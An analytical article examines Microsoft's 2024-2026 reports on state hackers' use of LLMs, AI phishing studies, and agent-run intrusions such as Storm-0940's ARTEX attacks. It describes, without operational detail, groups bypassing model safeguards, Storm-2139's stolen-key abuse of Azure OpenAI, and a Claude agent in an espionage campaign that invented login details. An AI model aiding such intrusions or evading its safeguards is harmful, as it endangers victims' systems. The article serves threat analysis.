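# Microsoft's assessments of state hackers' use of AI and of AI-powered defense

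## The February 2024 report on five state hacking groups

Microsoft sells AI systems and security software, and its Threat Intelligence unit tracks hacking groups and publishes its findings. Since February 2024 the company has reported on how groups working for Russia, China, Iran and North Korea use artificial intelligence. Much of that reporting concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can write and explain text and code, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Over the same period Microsoft has sold AI tools to security staff, arguing that AI can favor defenders. The company therefore earns money from the problem it reports on, which is a reason to look closely at how it gets its findings.

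A threat actor is a person or group that carries out cyberattacks and that investigators track under a code name. When Microsoft (2023) introduced its current naming system, its analysts were tracking more than 300 of them, including 160 that worked for states. Each full name combines an adjective, which distinguishes the group from others of the same origin, with a weather term, which gives the origin: Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran and Sleet for North Korea. Analysts label activity they cannot yet place with the word Storm and a four-digit number, which it sometimes keeps indefinitely. Before they give a group a full name, they want to know its tools, victims, motives and infrastructure (the servers, domains and accounts it works from).

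Other security firms have their own names for the same groups. Microsoft's reference table lists APT28 and Fancy Bear as other names for Forest Blizzard. Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike have since matched their lists of names, without trying to agree on a single standard.

Much of what Microsoft knows about these groups comes from telemetry, the data on activity that its products and services send back. In *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI*, published the same day as the February 2024 report, Microsoft counted more than 65 trillion security signals a day from cloud services, customers' devices and its own incident-response teams. By October 2025 the figure was above 100 trillion, according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). "Signal" is a vague unit, so these totals show little beyond how widely Microsoft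 can monitor activity. That reach is useful because a company whose software runs on the attacked machines has a good chance of learning which servers the attackers use. Microsoft was also a close partner of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and had invested billions of dollars in it, as Frank Bajak noted for the Associated Press in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use* (2024). Microsoft's analysts could therefore ask OpenAI to look for the same groups among its users.

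### From known servers to chatbot accounts

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft published *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, based on joint research with OpenAI. Microsoft Threat Intelligence analysts collected activity from infrastructure they had tied to groups they already knew. They passed their findings to OpenAI, which looked for the same actors on its own service. OpenAI then closed the accounts it had identified, and Microsoft sorted the groups' requests into categories.

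Microsoft covers the handover in one sentence. It does not say what linked a server to an account, such as an internet or email address, or how sure the companies were of each match. OpenAI's companion post, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), adds only that the company's investigators use its own models to help pursue leads and to analyze how adversaries interact with the service.

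In *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) concluded that the companies could only know all this by spying on chatbot sessions. He seems half right. A company that starts with a list of hostile servers can find the hostile conversations without reading everyone's, but it can't report that an Iranian group drafted an email to lure prominent feminists unless a person or a program has gone through that group's sessions. Some people objected to the word "spying" because, they said, everyone expects a cloud provider to monitor its users. In *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, Schneier took that objection as a sign of how far expectations of privacy had shifted.

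The companies knew these users were hackers before they looked at their questions, which matters for judging the findings. Tom Burt, then Microsoft's vice president for customer security, told Reuters that the hackers were using the technology "like any other user" (Carrier Management, 2024). If so, the questions alone would mostly not have given the groups away, since translating a technical paper is an ordinary thing to ask of a chatbot.

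### What each group asked for

Forest Blizzard belongs to Russian military intelligence. It targets government, defense, energy, transport and technology organizations as well as NGOs, and it has been extremely active against organizations connected with the war in Ukraine. It asked LLMs about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, and Microsoft thought the satellite questions might relate to conventional military operations. The group also sought help with basic scripts for tasks such as moving files and picking out data.

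In 2023, the North Korean group, Emerald Sleet, wrote to experts on North Korea while posing as universities and NGOs, hoping to get their views on policy. This is social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access or information. Social engineering by message is called phishing, or spear-phishing if the message is written for a particular target. Emerald Sleet used LLMs to find think tanks and experts to approach, and to draft text that Microsoft judged was likely meant for spear-phishing messages. It also asked the LLMs about publicly known software flaws, scripting and web technologies.

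Microsoft links Crimson Sandstorm to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Active since at least 2017, the group has targeted defense, shipping, transport, healthcare and technology, often by planting malware on websites that its targets visit. It used LLMs to write code for apps and websites, as well as phishing emails, including one aimed at feminists and another posing as a message from an international development agency. It also sought help with writing code that would evade detection and with disabling antivirus software.

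Two of the groups are Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon targets government, universities, communications infrastructure, oil and gas, and information technology, mostly in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal, as well as people anywhere who oppose China's policies. It used LLMs to research technologies and security tools, write and refine scripts, translate, and prepare messages for possible targets. Some of its requests concerned commands an intruder would need after breaking in. Salmon Typhoon, which has a history of attacking US defense contractors, government agencies and cryptographic technology firms, spent 2023 asking LLMs about intelligence agencies, notable individuals and regional politics, much as one would use a search engine. It also used LLMs to translate technical papers and fix coding errors, and showed interest in ways to hide things inside an operating system.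 The only refusal Microsoft mentions came when Salmon Typhoon asked a model for code that looked malicious.

Microsoft labeled each kind of use. The table matches the labels to the groups, and its last column lists the labels that Microsoft also defined in an appendix.

| Label (shortened) | Forest Blizzard (Russia) | Emerald Sleet (North Korea) | Crimson Sandstorm (Iran) | Charcoal Typhoon (China) | Salmon Typhoon (China) | In appendix |
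|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripting | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reconnaissance | yes | yes | | yes | yes | yes |
| Social engineering | | yes | yes | yes | | yes |
| Commands after a break-in | | | | yes | yes | no |
| Vulnerability research | | yes | | | | yes |
| Evading detection | | | yes | | | yes |
| Technical translation | | | | | yes | no |

The report lists scripting help for all five groups, reconnaissance for four and social engineering for three. These counts can mislead because a single label can cover very different activities. "Reconnaissance" includes both Emerald Sleet choosing people to deceive and Forest Blizzard reading about radar. The labels also reflect what a group asked about, whether or not it got anything useful back. Crimson Sandstorm's label for evading detection, for example, is based on attempts.

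The appendix lists nine categories of AI use, four of which Microsoft assigns to none of the five groups: developing tools and malware, crafting payloads (the part of an attack that does the harm), getting around security features such as two-factor login, and what Microsoft calls resource development, which includes operational planning. Microsoft says the list draws on "other potential misuse of AI" as well as on its cases. The list was meant to extend ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogs of attack techniques maintained by the nonprofit MITRE, and a catalog can reasonably include techniques that nobody has yet been caught using. But readers who take the appendix as a list of observed behavior will credit state hackers with four kinds of AI use, including some of the most alarming on the list, for which Microsoft presented no case. Microsoft also applied its categories rather loosely. Two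 labels it gave to groups are missing from the appendix, and Charcoal Typhoon's profile mentions help with developing tools although the group does not carry the development label.

### What the companies concluded

Microsoft's two main findings were that the companies had not yet observed threat actors using AI to develop "particularly novel or unique" attack or abuse techniques, and that their research had not identified "significant attacks employing the LLMs we monitor closely". In summary, Microsoft said attackers were treating AI as another productivity tool.

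The profiles fit that summary well. Emerald Sleet was already writing to experts on North Korea and used an LLM to find more of them. Crimson Sandstorm already relied on deception and custom malware, and it asked for help with phishing and code. This fit is some evidence for the summary because the companies began from infrastructure. If they had selected accounts by the content of the questions, they would have expected to find activity that matched the groups' usual behavior.

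OpenAI's companion post matches Microsoft's account group by group, in milder words. OpenAI wrote that the five groups generally wanted to query open-source information, translate, find coding errors and run basic coding tasks. It also wrote that this activity was consistent with earlier tests with outside security experts, in which GPT-4 offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious work beyond what people could already do with public tools that use no AI. The tests may well have been sound, but the behavior of five groups adds little to them, because what people ask of a new tool in its first year is weak evidence of what the tool can do. Microsoft described several of these groups as exploring.

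Neither company would tell Reuters how much activity there had been or how many accounts they had suspended. Bajak wrote that the activity came chiefly from Iran and North Korea and less from Russia and China, but the published profiles contain no numbers to check this against. Microsoft also doesn't connect any email drafted with an LLM to a person who received it, so readers can't tell what would count as "significant attacks". The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected what it called "groundless smears". Outsiders had only the companies' word and the plausibility of the claims, which is considerable because the claims are so modest. Some critics at the time came close to saying that the report was meant to frighten people into buying security products, but a firm with that aim could have written something much scarier.

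Along with the findings, Microsoft announced four principles for dealing with such users. It would act against any threat actor it identified on its own AI services, for instance by disabling accounts or limiting access. If it detected one using another company's AI, it would promptly notify that company and share the relevant data so the company could verify the finding and apply its own policies. It would regularly exchange information with others in the field. And it would inform the public, "as appropriate", about the actions it took and the nature and extent of the use it had detected.

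Microsoft's rule for its own services bars people based on who they are. Burt told Reuters that the company did not want these actors to have the technology, whether or not they had broken a law or the terms of service. That follows from the findings, because a rule against malicious requests would have allowed most of what the five groups did. The ban did not cover Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Burt defended the difference by saying that the AI was new and powerful. The companies described in some detail how the groups used AI, but declined the same day to say how extensive that use was.

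### The limits of a monitored service

The same dependence on identity limits the findings, because a search that starts from known groups can miss unknown ones. If a team that nobody had yet named was using ChatGPT in 2023, it was not on Microsoft's list, and by Burt's description its questions would have looked like everyone else's. The five groups were also a small part of the 160 state actors that Microsoft was tracking. Microsoft does not say how many of the others it searched for without success, so the findings don't show how common LLM use was.

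Known groups could also escape detection. A group that opened its chatbot account from a connection with no link to its attack servers would have been much harder to match. Hackers would probably take that precaution for their most sensitive work but not for translating a paper, so the method would tend to pick up routine uses. The size of this bias is unknown, but it fairly clearly favors the companies' conclusion.

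Microsoft's evidence, as Bajak reported, came entirely from LLMs that the two partners own. It therefore didn't cover any use of rivals' services or of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run out of the developer's sight. In October 2025, OpenAI's investigators described Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to research and refine phishing automation meant to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) quotes Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator at OpenAI, as saying that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how threat actors use any one model.

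Microsoft can answer that it never claimed more. It called its five cases a sample, chosen to represent techniques the industry would need to track, and described them as "early-stage, incremental moves". It wrote "not yet", and it limited its finding about significant attacks to the models it monitored. OpenAI admitted that it could not stop every instance of misuse. I think this answer successfully defends the text.

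The evidence supports the claim that five known groups did ordinary things with AI on the accounts OpenAI managed to match to them, but not the broader claim that state hackers were getting little out of AI in 2023.

OpenAI has continued to use infrastructure to recognize such users. OpenAI (2025) reported banning ChatGPT accounts that used infrastructure related to Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda, two Chinese groups that were not among the five.

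### Google's findings on Gemini

In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), a study of how government-backed hackers used Gemini, Google's own LLM. The study was much broader than Microsoft's. According to Computer Weekly's *How government hackers are trying to exploit Google Gemini AI*, Google found government actors from at least 20 countries using Gemini, with the heaviest use by groups based in China and Iran. Its conclusion was close to Microsoft's. The hackers worked faster and in higher volume, Fortune (2025) reported, but Google had not observed them using AI to discover new software vulnerabilities or develop unprecedented kinds of attack.

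Two companies with separate models and analysts thus reached much the same result, so Microsoft's finding is unlikely to be a quirk of its five cases. The agreement is weaker evidence about how hackers use other AI tools, since Google also looked at users of its own service.

Google's assessment had changed by November 2025, when its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that adversaries had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains and were deploying new kinds of AI-enabled malware in active operations. The report still called this development nascent, and in February 2026 Google said it had not yet observed state groups achieving breakthrough capabilities. One of the November cases involved APT28, the group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard. In June 2025 Google identified the group using malware against Ukraine that queried an LLM for commands to run on a victim's computer, in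 order to collect documents and system information. The malware used a version of Qwen, an open-weight model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face, probably with stolen access credentials. It therefore did not depend on OpenAI, which had closed the group's accounts sixteen months earlier.

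## Phishing and propaganda: the figures in the 2024 and 2025 Digital Defense Reports

In February 2024 Microsoft gave no numbers for hackers' use of AI. Its annual Digital Defense Report, which covers July to June, has since included several. Some come from Microsoft's own monitoring, but the best known, a 54 percent click rate for AI-written phishing emails, comes from an academic experiment on 101 people.

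### Ratings in 2024

The 2024 edition came out in October 2024, eight months after the report on the five hacking groups. Its launch post, *Escalating Cyber Threats Demand Stronger Global Defense and Cooperation* (2024), described criminals and state hackers as still experimenting with AI. The findings about states concerned influence operations, in which a government covertly tries to shift opinion abroad. China's operators favored AI-made images, while Russia's worked more with AI audio. A chart rated how much China, Russia, and Iran with its proxies used AI text, images, and audio or video, on a scale of low, medium or high.

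Ratings like these are the judgments of Microsoft's analysts, and outsiders can't check them. Microsoft added that it had not seen the content "being effective in swaying audiences". This is similar to its February finding of no novel technique, since in both cases states were using AI with little apparent benefit. Microsoft is much less able to judge propaganda than hacking, though. It can find a fake video and see how widely it spreads, but it has no good way to tell whether it changed viewers' minds.

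### The count of AI-made content

In the 2025 edition, Microsoft (2025) added a chart counting "assessed AI content samples" from state adversary groups by the date they appeared on a media platform, from January 2023 to July 2025. The vertical axis runs to 250, but the accompanying text gives no values.

The differing figures in the press appear to be readings of that chart. David Klepper (2025) of the Associated Press, in *Microsoft: Russia, China increasingly using AI to escalate cyberattacks on the US*, wrote that Microsoft had identified more than 200 instances in July 2025, more than double the number in July 2024 and more than ten times the number in 2023. Lily Zhou (2025), in *Microsoft: Sharp Increase in Ai-Aided Cyberattacks From Russia, China*, gave the same total but said it was more than four times the July 2024 number. Both can be right, since a number that has quadrupled has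 also doubled, but they imply different starting points. If the 2025 figure is a little over 200, Klepper's wording allows about 100 samples in July 2024 and Zhou's only about 50.

Microsoft also doesn't state whether each point on the chart shows one month's samples or a running total. Klepper and Zhou both took the figures as monthly. If they are a running total, the 200 samples cover the two and a half years since the start of 2023, and only some of them date from July 2025. That would be far less propaganda than 200 samples in a single month, but it would still show growth. By Zhou's figures, a running total would mean roughly 150 new samples in the last twelve months, compared with about 50 in the eighteen months before.

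The samples are counted by the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center, which Microsoft says tracks state influence campaigns and the malicious use of AI. The team counts a sample when it finds it, decides that AI made it and attributes it to a state. The charted count can therefore rise because states post more AI content, the team searches more or it gets better at recognizing such content. The count can also fall if the fakes become convincing enough to escape detection. Microsoft doesn't say how many items the team examined, so readers can't use the count to work out what share of state propaganda is made with AI. Microsoft also doesn't define a sample, which might be a single post or a video that hundreds of accounts copied.

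Microsoft tried to go beyond counting with a second chart, which scores Chinese, Iranian and Russian content from 0 to 10 for sophistication and for impact in the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. The impact score combines the content's potential stakes, its reach, and how long it persists across platforms and audiences. Reach and persistence describe exposure, and "potential stakes" describes what might have happened, so none of the three measures persuasion. Beside the charts, Microsoft wrote that combining AI with conventional hacking methods had made influence operations "more effective". This is a stronger claim than it made in 2024, and neither chart supports it.

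Microsoft also described a new kind of "AI-first" actor that floods the information space with synthetic media until audiences stop caring and detection systems can't keep up. A count of about 200 samples seems low for a flood. Each sample may represent a great many posts, the team may catch only a small part of what is out there, or the flood may still be mostly a forecast. Microsoft's figures don't show which explanation is right.

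The chart counts media content, such as fake news anchors on social networks, and posting such content is not an intrusion into a computer system. Both news headlines nevertheless presented the count as evidence of AI-aided cyberattacks.

### Where the 54 percent comes from

On its page about phishing, Microsoft wrote that AI-automated emails "achieved 54% click-through rates compared to 12% for standard attempts", a 4.5-fold difference. It added that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, and for this it cited a preprint from the Harvard Kennedy School and others, in a note that mentions only the finding on profit. The click rates come from the same preprint but have no note of their own.

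Readers could easily mistake these rates for Microsoft's own data. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* quoted them and then explained that most of the report's data came from Microsoft's fiscal year. Microsoft's infographic *AI's double-edged influence* (2025) added to the confusion by printing 54 percent against 12 without naming the study. Its endnote credits Microsoft's incident-response team with all data that has no other stated source, which is wrong for these two numbers.

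Microsoft took the figure from an outside source, although it screens 5 billion emails a day. A mail provider can rarely tell whether a person or a program wrote a message, so comparing the two requires sending both kinds and recording who clicks.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) measured how many of 101 volunteers clicked a link in a phishing email, which led to a harmless survey. The researchers included Bruce Schneier, who had accused Microsoft of spying on chatbot users. They recruited the volunteers with flyers and email lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work and expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly split them into four groups of about 25 and revealed the deception afterward.

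| Type of email | How closely it fitted the recipient | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email (control group) | Slightly: it mentioned a research seminar | 12% |
| Written by human experts | One message for the whole group, offering students and researchers a collaboration | 54% |
| Written by AI, fully automated | A separate message for each person, based on an online search | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | The same, with a person able to step in | 56% |

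Microsoft reported the first and third rows but left out the second, the experts' rate, which was the same as the AI's. The gap between 12 and 54 percent comes mostly from tailoring the message to its reader, whether a person or an AI does it. By 2026 researchers in the field took that effect for granted. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cites earlier work showing that personalized phishing generally beats the untargeted kind, and tests instead how suspicious people find AI-written messages compared with real spear-phishing. That is a fairer comparison than Microsoft's, because both kinds of message are written for a particular target.

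The numbers are also imprecise. Twelve percent of 25 people is three people, and 54 percent is 13 or 14. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 30 percent for the ordinary email and from about 35 to 72 percent for the AI's. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the multiple of 4.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 14. The tie between AI and experts is even less certain. Heiding and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a large effect, and with groups this small, a true difference of 20 points in either direction could have produced a tie.

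The volunteers may also have been easier to reach than ordinary targets. They had told the researchers where they worked and what they worked on, which helped the software find the right person even when the name was common, and they were expecting messages from strangers. This probably affected all four groups, so it casts more doubt on the absolute rates than on the ranking. A click is also only the start of an attack, and nobody in the experiment gave up a password.

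### Cheaper, not more persuasive

If experts and AI persuade equally well, the attacker's gain must come from lower costs. The experts' single email worked because its 25 readers led similar lives. Several thousand people with different jobs would require many such emails, and paying experts to research and write them would soon cost more than the fraud brought in. Software can research each person and write a new message for very little money. In the experiment, its research was accurate and useful for 88 percent of the participants and produced a wrong profile for 4 percent. Studies from a year earlier had found that AI still needed a person's help to match the experts.

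The 50-fold figure comes from an economic analysis in the same paper, which estimated that AI could raise phishing profits by up to 50 times for larger audiences, provided the attacker recovers the cost of building the tool. Microsoft's wording ("has the potential to") is fair, because nobody observed a criminal earning 50 times more. Microsoft also correctly attributes the potential gain to AI's ability to scale targeted attacks to thousands of people at minimal cost.

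This kind of saving should matter most to criminals, who profit by targeting many people. A state group such as Emerald Sleet, which writes to a limited circle of experts on North Korea, already has staff who can spend a morning on one email. An LLM helps it write somewhat faster and in better English, and could let it approach more people, but it would have no use for most of a 50-fold return that depends on thousands of targets.

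On its summary page for the 2025 report, Microsoft (2025) describes AI-driven phishing as "three times more effective than traditional campaigns". Fifty-four is 4.5 times 12, or 350 percent more, which is the figure Heiding and colleagues give in their abstract. Microsoft most likely rounded that 350 percent down to "three times more". If so, the three versions in circulation all describe the same 16 or 17 clicks, and a reader who sees them separately could mistake them for three studies that roughly agree.

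Microsoft's page on phishing omits the other half of the paper, on defense. Heiding and colleagues asked LLMs to judge whether emails were suspicious. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught 97.25 percent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is far too few to show how often a filter would raise false alarms in an office that receives thousands of legitimate emails a day. The researchers still concluded that language models raise attackers' incentives "far more than they benefit defenders", which is close to the opposite of the argument Microsoft uses to sell AI security products.

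Microsoft's own incident-response data show no jump in phishing. Intruders got in through phishing in 8 percent of cases in the year to June 2024 and 6 percent in the year to June 2025, while other social engineering rose from 8 to 10 percent, so the total stayed at 16 percent. (The report's key takeaways attribute 28 percent of breaches to phishing and social engineering together, and Microsoft doesn't reconcile the two figures.) AI may still have made a difference, since better filters could have offset better lures. But these data mean that the case for a phishing surge in Microsoft's 2025 report rests on the experiment.

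### Other claims about AI in the 2025 report

Microsoft wrote that identity attacks, or attempts to get into people's accounts, rose by 32 percent in the first half of 2025, and that this "may reflect" AI-written lures. According to the preceding page, more than 97 percent of identity attacks are bulk password guessing, which requires no lure. Even if all the remaining attacks were new and the work of AI, they would explain only about an eighth of the rise. The infographic omits the "may" and puts the 32 percent figure under the heading "AI makes identity attacks easier".

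According to the 2025 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft blocked $4 billion in fraud between April 2024 and April 2025, by its own count. The text describes many of the schemes as "likely aided by AI content", but the graphic next to it omits "likely" and calls them "many AI-enabled". The report also states that the use of AI-generated identity documents grew by 195 percent worldwide, citing an article on the technology site TechRadar.

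The report also mixes forecasts with observations. In the introduction, two Microsoft executives wrote that autonomous malware and AI agents "are now capable of adapting their tactics on the fly". Ten pages later, the report lists malware that spreads without human help and agents that adapt to a network's defenses among the threats that Microsoft expected to grow in the coming year, and it describes them with verbs like "will" and "could". A diagram of about twenty ways to use AI in attacks, from translation to ransom negotiations, has the same weakness as the appendix of February 2024, because it gives no group names or frequencies. In the next edition, Microsoft (2026) went further and wrote that AI was "compressing attack timelines".

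### Money and espionage

State hackers account for a small part of the attacks Microsoft handles, though they get much of the attention in these reports. At the launch of the 2025 edition, Microsoft said financial gain drove "at least 52%" of incidents with a known motive, while espionage alone drove 4 percent. The figures come from customers who called in its incident-response team. The 52 percent combines extortion, at 33 percent, with ransomware or destruction, at 19 percent. Data theft made up another 37 percent, and in 7 percent attackers were setting up infrastructure for use against others.

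Microsoft's "at least" is reasonable because many thieves steal data to sell it. But it may not hold, because an attacker can also destroy data for reasons other than money.

The 4 percent figure is a poor measure of how much states do. Victims are less likely to call for help over espionage than over ransomware, because skilled spies go unnoticed, and some of the data theft may well have been espionage that investigators couldn't identify. States also steal for money. That year Microsoft saw a North Korean group join a ransomware operation as an affiliate for the first time, and such a case would presumably count as extortion. Still, Microsoft's summary for policymakers (2025) stated flatly that criminals carry out "the vast majority of attacks", and these biases would have to be enormous to overturn that. The figure also excludes state-made AI content, because a propaganda video is not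 an intrusion.

### Storm-2139

The 2025 report's detailed case of AI service abuse also involves criminals. In July 2024 Microsoft discovered a network, which it calls Storm-2139, that was using stolen API keys, the credentials a customer's software uses to log in to a paid service. The keys gave the network access to several AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, and its tools bypassed the services' safety measures. Some members developed the tools, others adapted and distributed them, and the end users made thousands of abusive images, including celebrity deepfakes and sexually explicit pictures.

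Barring users by identity, as Microsoft did with the five state groups, is harder when someone uses a stolen key, because the activity at first appears to come from the paying customer who owns the key. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit instead traced the images, using public information and tools that identify where content came from.

In December 2024 the unit filed a civil complaint to seize the main website the network used to communicate, and the seizure produced more evidence. Some members went quiet, while others blamed one another, published personal details of the lawyers and investigators, or came forward with names. Microsoft named the key developers and providers in an amended complaint in February 2025, and in March it referred the case to the US Department of Justice, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol.

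## AI in intrusions: Microsoft's findings of 2026

In February 2024, Microsoft knew about state hackers' use of AI mainly from their chatbot accounts. Its 2026 reports cover the use of AI in the operations themselves, from fake job applications to break-ins by AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps using tools. In March, Microsoft saw only early experiments with agents, but by late October one of its executives was writing about a wave of AI-driven attacks.

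### Accelerator and weapon

*AI as tradecraft*, published by Microsoft on 6 March 2026, distinguishes AI used as an accelerator from AI used as a weapon. Judging by its examples, AI is an accelerator when it speeds up work that a person directs, such as translating a message, fixing a script or summarizing stolen files. It is a weapon when it carries out part of the attack itself, as in malware that queries a model while running. Microsoft had mostly observed acceleration. Even after breaking in, attackers mainly used AI as an "on-demand research assistant" to make sense of an unfamiliar network.

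The main example is Jasper Sleet, Microsoft's name for North Korean IT workers who get remote jobs under false identities, probably to earn money. They have AI pick out the skills employers want from job advertisements, then build an identity to match, with a name and email address that suit the supposed nationality. They use the app Faceswap to put their own faces into stolen identity documents and to make polished portraits for their resumes. In interviews, they use voice-changing software to hide their accents. Once hired, they use AI to translate messages, answer colleagues in a consistent tone and write code in areas they don't know well.

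The workers in this scheme don't need to break in, because their employers give them access. AI makes it easier for them to create and maintain false identities. Microsoft published two resumes that anyone can inspect, with different names and versions of the same photograph. It has also disrupted thousands of accounts tied to fraudulent IT workers, but that number covers the whole scheme and doesn't show how many of the workers used AI.

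Coral Sleet, another North Korean group, uses AI in ways closer to ordinary hacking. It has used AI coding tools to write, refine and rewrite malware, and AI agents to help build fake company websites, set up servers, and test and deploy the malware. It has also bypassed models' safeguards to generate malicious code.

Microsoft infers AI authorship partly from the code. In a sample of Coral Sleet's OtterCookie malware, it found green check marks for successful requests, red crosses for errors, and conversational comments such as "For now, we will just report that manual start is needed". Microsoft also advises defenders to look for long names that restate the obvious, unnecessary layers of structure, and inconsistent naming.

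The comments are probably the best of these signs, since AI coding assistants often explain a stopgap in this way and malware authors have little reason to. The others are weak, because many human programmers write bloated and inconsistent code. Microsoft gives no error rate, so readers can't tell how often the same signs appear in malware that people wrote unaided. A careful attacker can also delete emojis and comments in seconds, so the method mostly catches careless ones. Microsoft describes the features as "consistent with AI-assisted creation", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows.

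In March, Microsoft concluded that people still controlled goals, targets and the decision to deploy. It saw "early signals" of a shift toward agents but no large-scale use, and attributed the lack of large-scale use largely to unreliability and operational risk. Malware that queries a model as it runs, like the program Google had found Forest Blizzard using in Ukraine, still looked experimental. Microsoft's conclusion was reasonable, but it could have missed some agents because their commands can look much like a person's or a script's in a victim's logs.

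### From assisted espionage to automated extortion

Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report came out on 1 October and covers July 2025 to June 2026. *The CISO Cheat Sheet to Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2026*, a summary for heads of security, describes how attacks became more autonomous (Microsoft, 2026). Between September and November 2025, AI helped run an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uncovered. Between April and June 2026, models completed whole attacks in laboratories. In July 2026, autonomous attacks appeared in the real world. This was after the report's normal period, so most of its annual statistics predate the development that Microsoft treats as most serious.

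Anthropic found hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, and assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese-sponsored. TheBlaze's *Unprecedented AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting sophisticated cyberattack* quotes Anthropic's belief that this was the "first documented case of a large-scale cyberattack executed without substantial human intervention". Anthropic could see the agent at work because the hackers were using its service. Microsoft lacked that visibility, and its annual report relied on Anthropic's monitoring for the clearest example of a state using agents.

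Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account because it included no technical traces, such as server addresses, that others could check. They also questioned how much Claude had done alone. Anthropic partly addressed these objections in its report, saying that people made the key decisions in each operation and that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or invented login details. Anthropic also said it had notified the affected organizations and worked with the authorities, who could check more than the public could. In its summary, Microsoft wrote only that AI "assists in orchestrating" the campaign, which is a milder claim than Anthropic's and easier to defend.

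In the laboratory test, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed a 32-step attack on an imitation company network without human help. An attack that long is a hard test of reliability, and Microsoft had said in March that a lack of reliability was one of the main things holding agents back. An agent that never retries would finish all 32 steps in only 19 percent of attempts if it got each step right 95 percent of the time, and in 72 percent of attempts if it got each step right 99 percent of the time.

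Real agents do retry, however. The imitation network had no defenders, so a failed step had no consequences for the agent, while on a guarded network each failure might set off an alarm. The test is good evidence that these models can plan an intrusion and link its steps together, but not evidence that they can do so unnoticed.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar result. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Microsoft calls this an independent finding, but the two tests seem so alike that they may not be separate confirmations.

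Microsoft also estimates that open-weight models are about seven months behind closed ones at running attacks. If that lag holds, open-weight models should match the spring results between about November 2026 and January 2027. Companies such as OpenAI could not then stop attackers who use open-weight models by closing their accounts.

The first documented automated ransomware extortion attack, which the cloud security firm Sysdig named JADEPUFFER, followed in early July 2026. Microsoft saw AI-run intrusions that shared elements with it and linked some of this activity to a group it calls Storm-3168. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) reports that the intruders used compromised service principals, which are identities that software uses to log in to Microsoft's Azure cloud, to explore customers' systems, delete resources and try to get more credentials.

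Neither Sysdig's name nor Microsoft's summary links these attacks to a state. Microsoft hasn't fully identified Storm-3168. The extortion suggests criminals, although North Korean hackers also extort money. In the intrusions resembling JADEPUFFER, the attackers consistently got in through internet-facing services with known software flaws.

Microsoft says that the volume of AI-run activity remains low and that people still meaningfully direct most complex intrusions. It also repeats its 2024 finding that attackers have no new methods, but now draws a more worrying conclusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, James Coker (2026) quotes Microsoft's warning that the increase in scale and speed "creates an immediate problem for defenders".

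### Storm-0940 and the ConnectWise attack

Three weeks after the report, Microsoft published its own case of state-aligned hackers using AI. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) describes how Storm-0940 attacked customers of ConnectWise, which sells IT management software. The group used ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, the practice of attacking an organization's systems to find their weaknesses. ARTEX directs a team of AI agents, works with any AI model and needs little human involvement.

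ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service protects customers' data in Microsoft 365, so customers had already given it access to their systems. The attackers used stolen Cloud Backup credentials to enter through that connection. In some customers' systems, the agents then explored the user directory, added credentials that would let them return, and changed privileged roles. Most of the group's targeting failed, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). In several instances, though, the hackers gained privileged access less than three hours after they first targeted an organization. Microsoft did not say how many customers the hackers had compromised.

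Microsoft again began its attribution with infrastructure, matching internet addresses that ConnectWise had published to addresses from its own investigations of Storm-0940, which it had traced back to 2021. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson had denied knowledge of earlier attacks with ARTEX.

Microsoft's most striking number is weaker evidence of what AI adds than it seems. Microsoft said that Storm-0940 used ARTEX to reach more than 2,250 tenants (customers' separate areas of Microsoft's cloud) "at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". Kapko gives the same rate as the peak for failed logins in a password-guessing campaign just before the ConnectWise attack. That campaign targeted eight organizations over four days and didn't succeed. Its 151,000 failed logins average about 26 a minute, and nearly 98 percent of the activity consisted of lockout responses, so the group was mostly trying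 accounts that had stopped accepting guesses. Ordinary scripts can also guess passwords quickly. The three-hour figure is better evidence of what agents add, though it would be more informative if compared with the group's times from before it had agents.

The security firm Huntress had its own data on the attack. Its *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes scripted tools controlled by an operator and calls this consistent with Microsoft's account of an AI agent. The evidence supports the claim of automation and suggests that a person stayed in charge, but scripts without any AI could leave similar traces.

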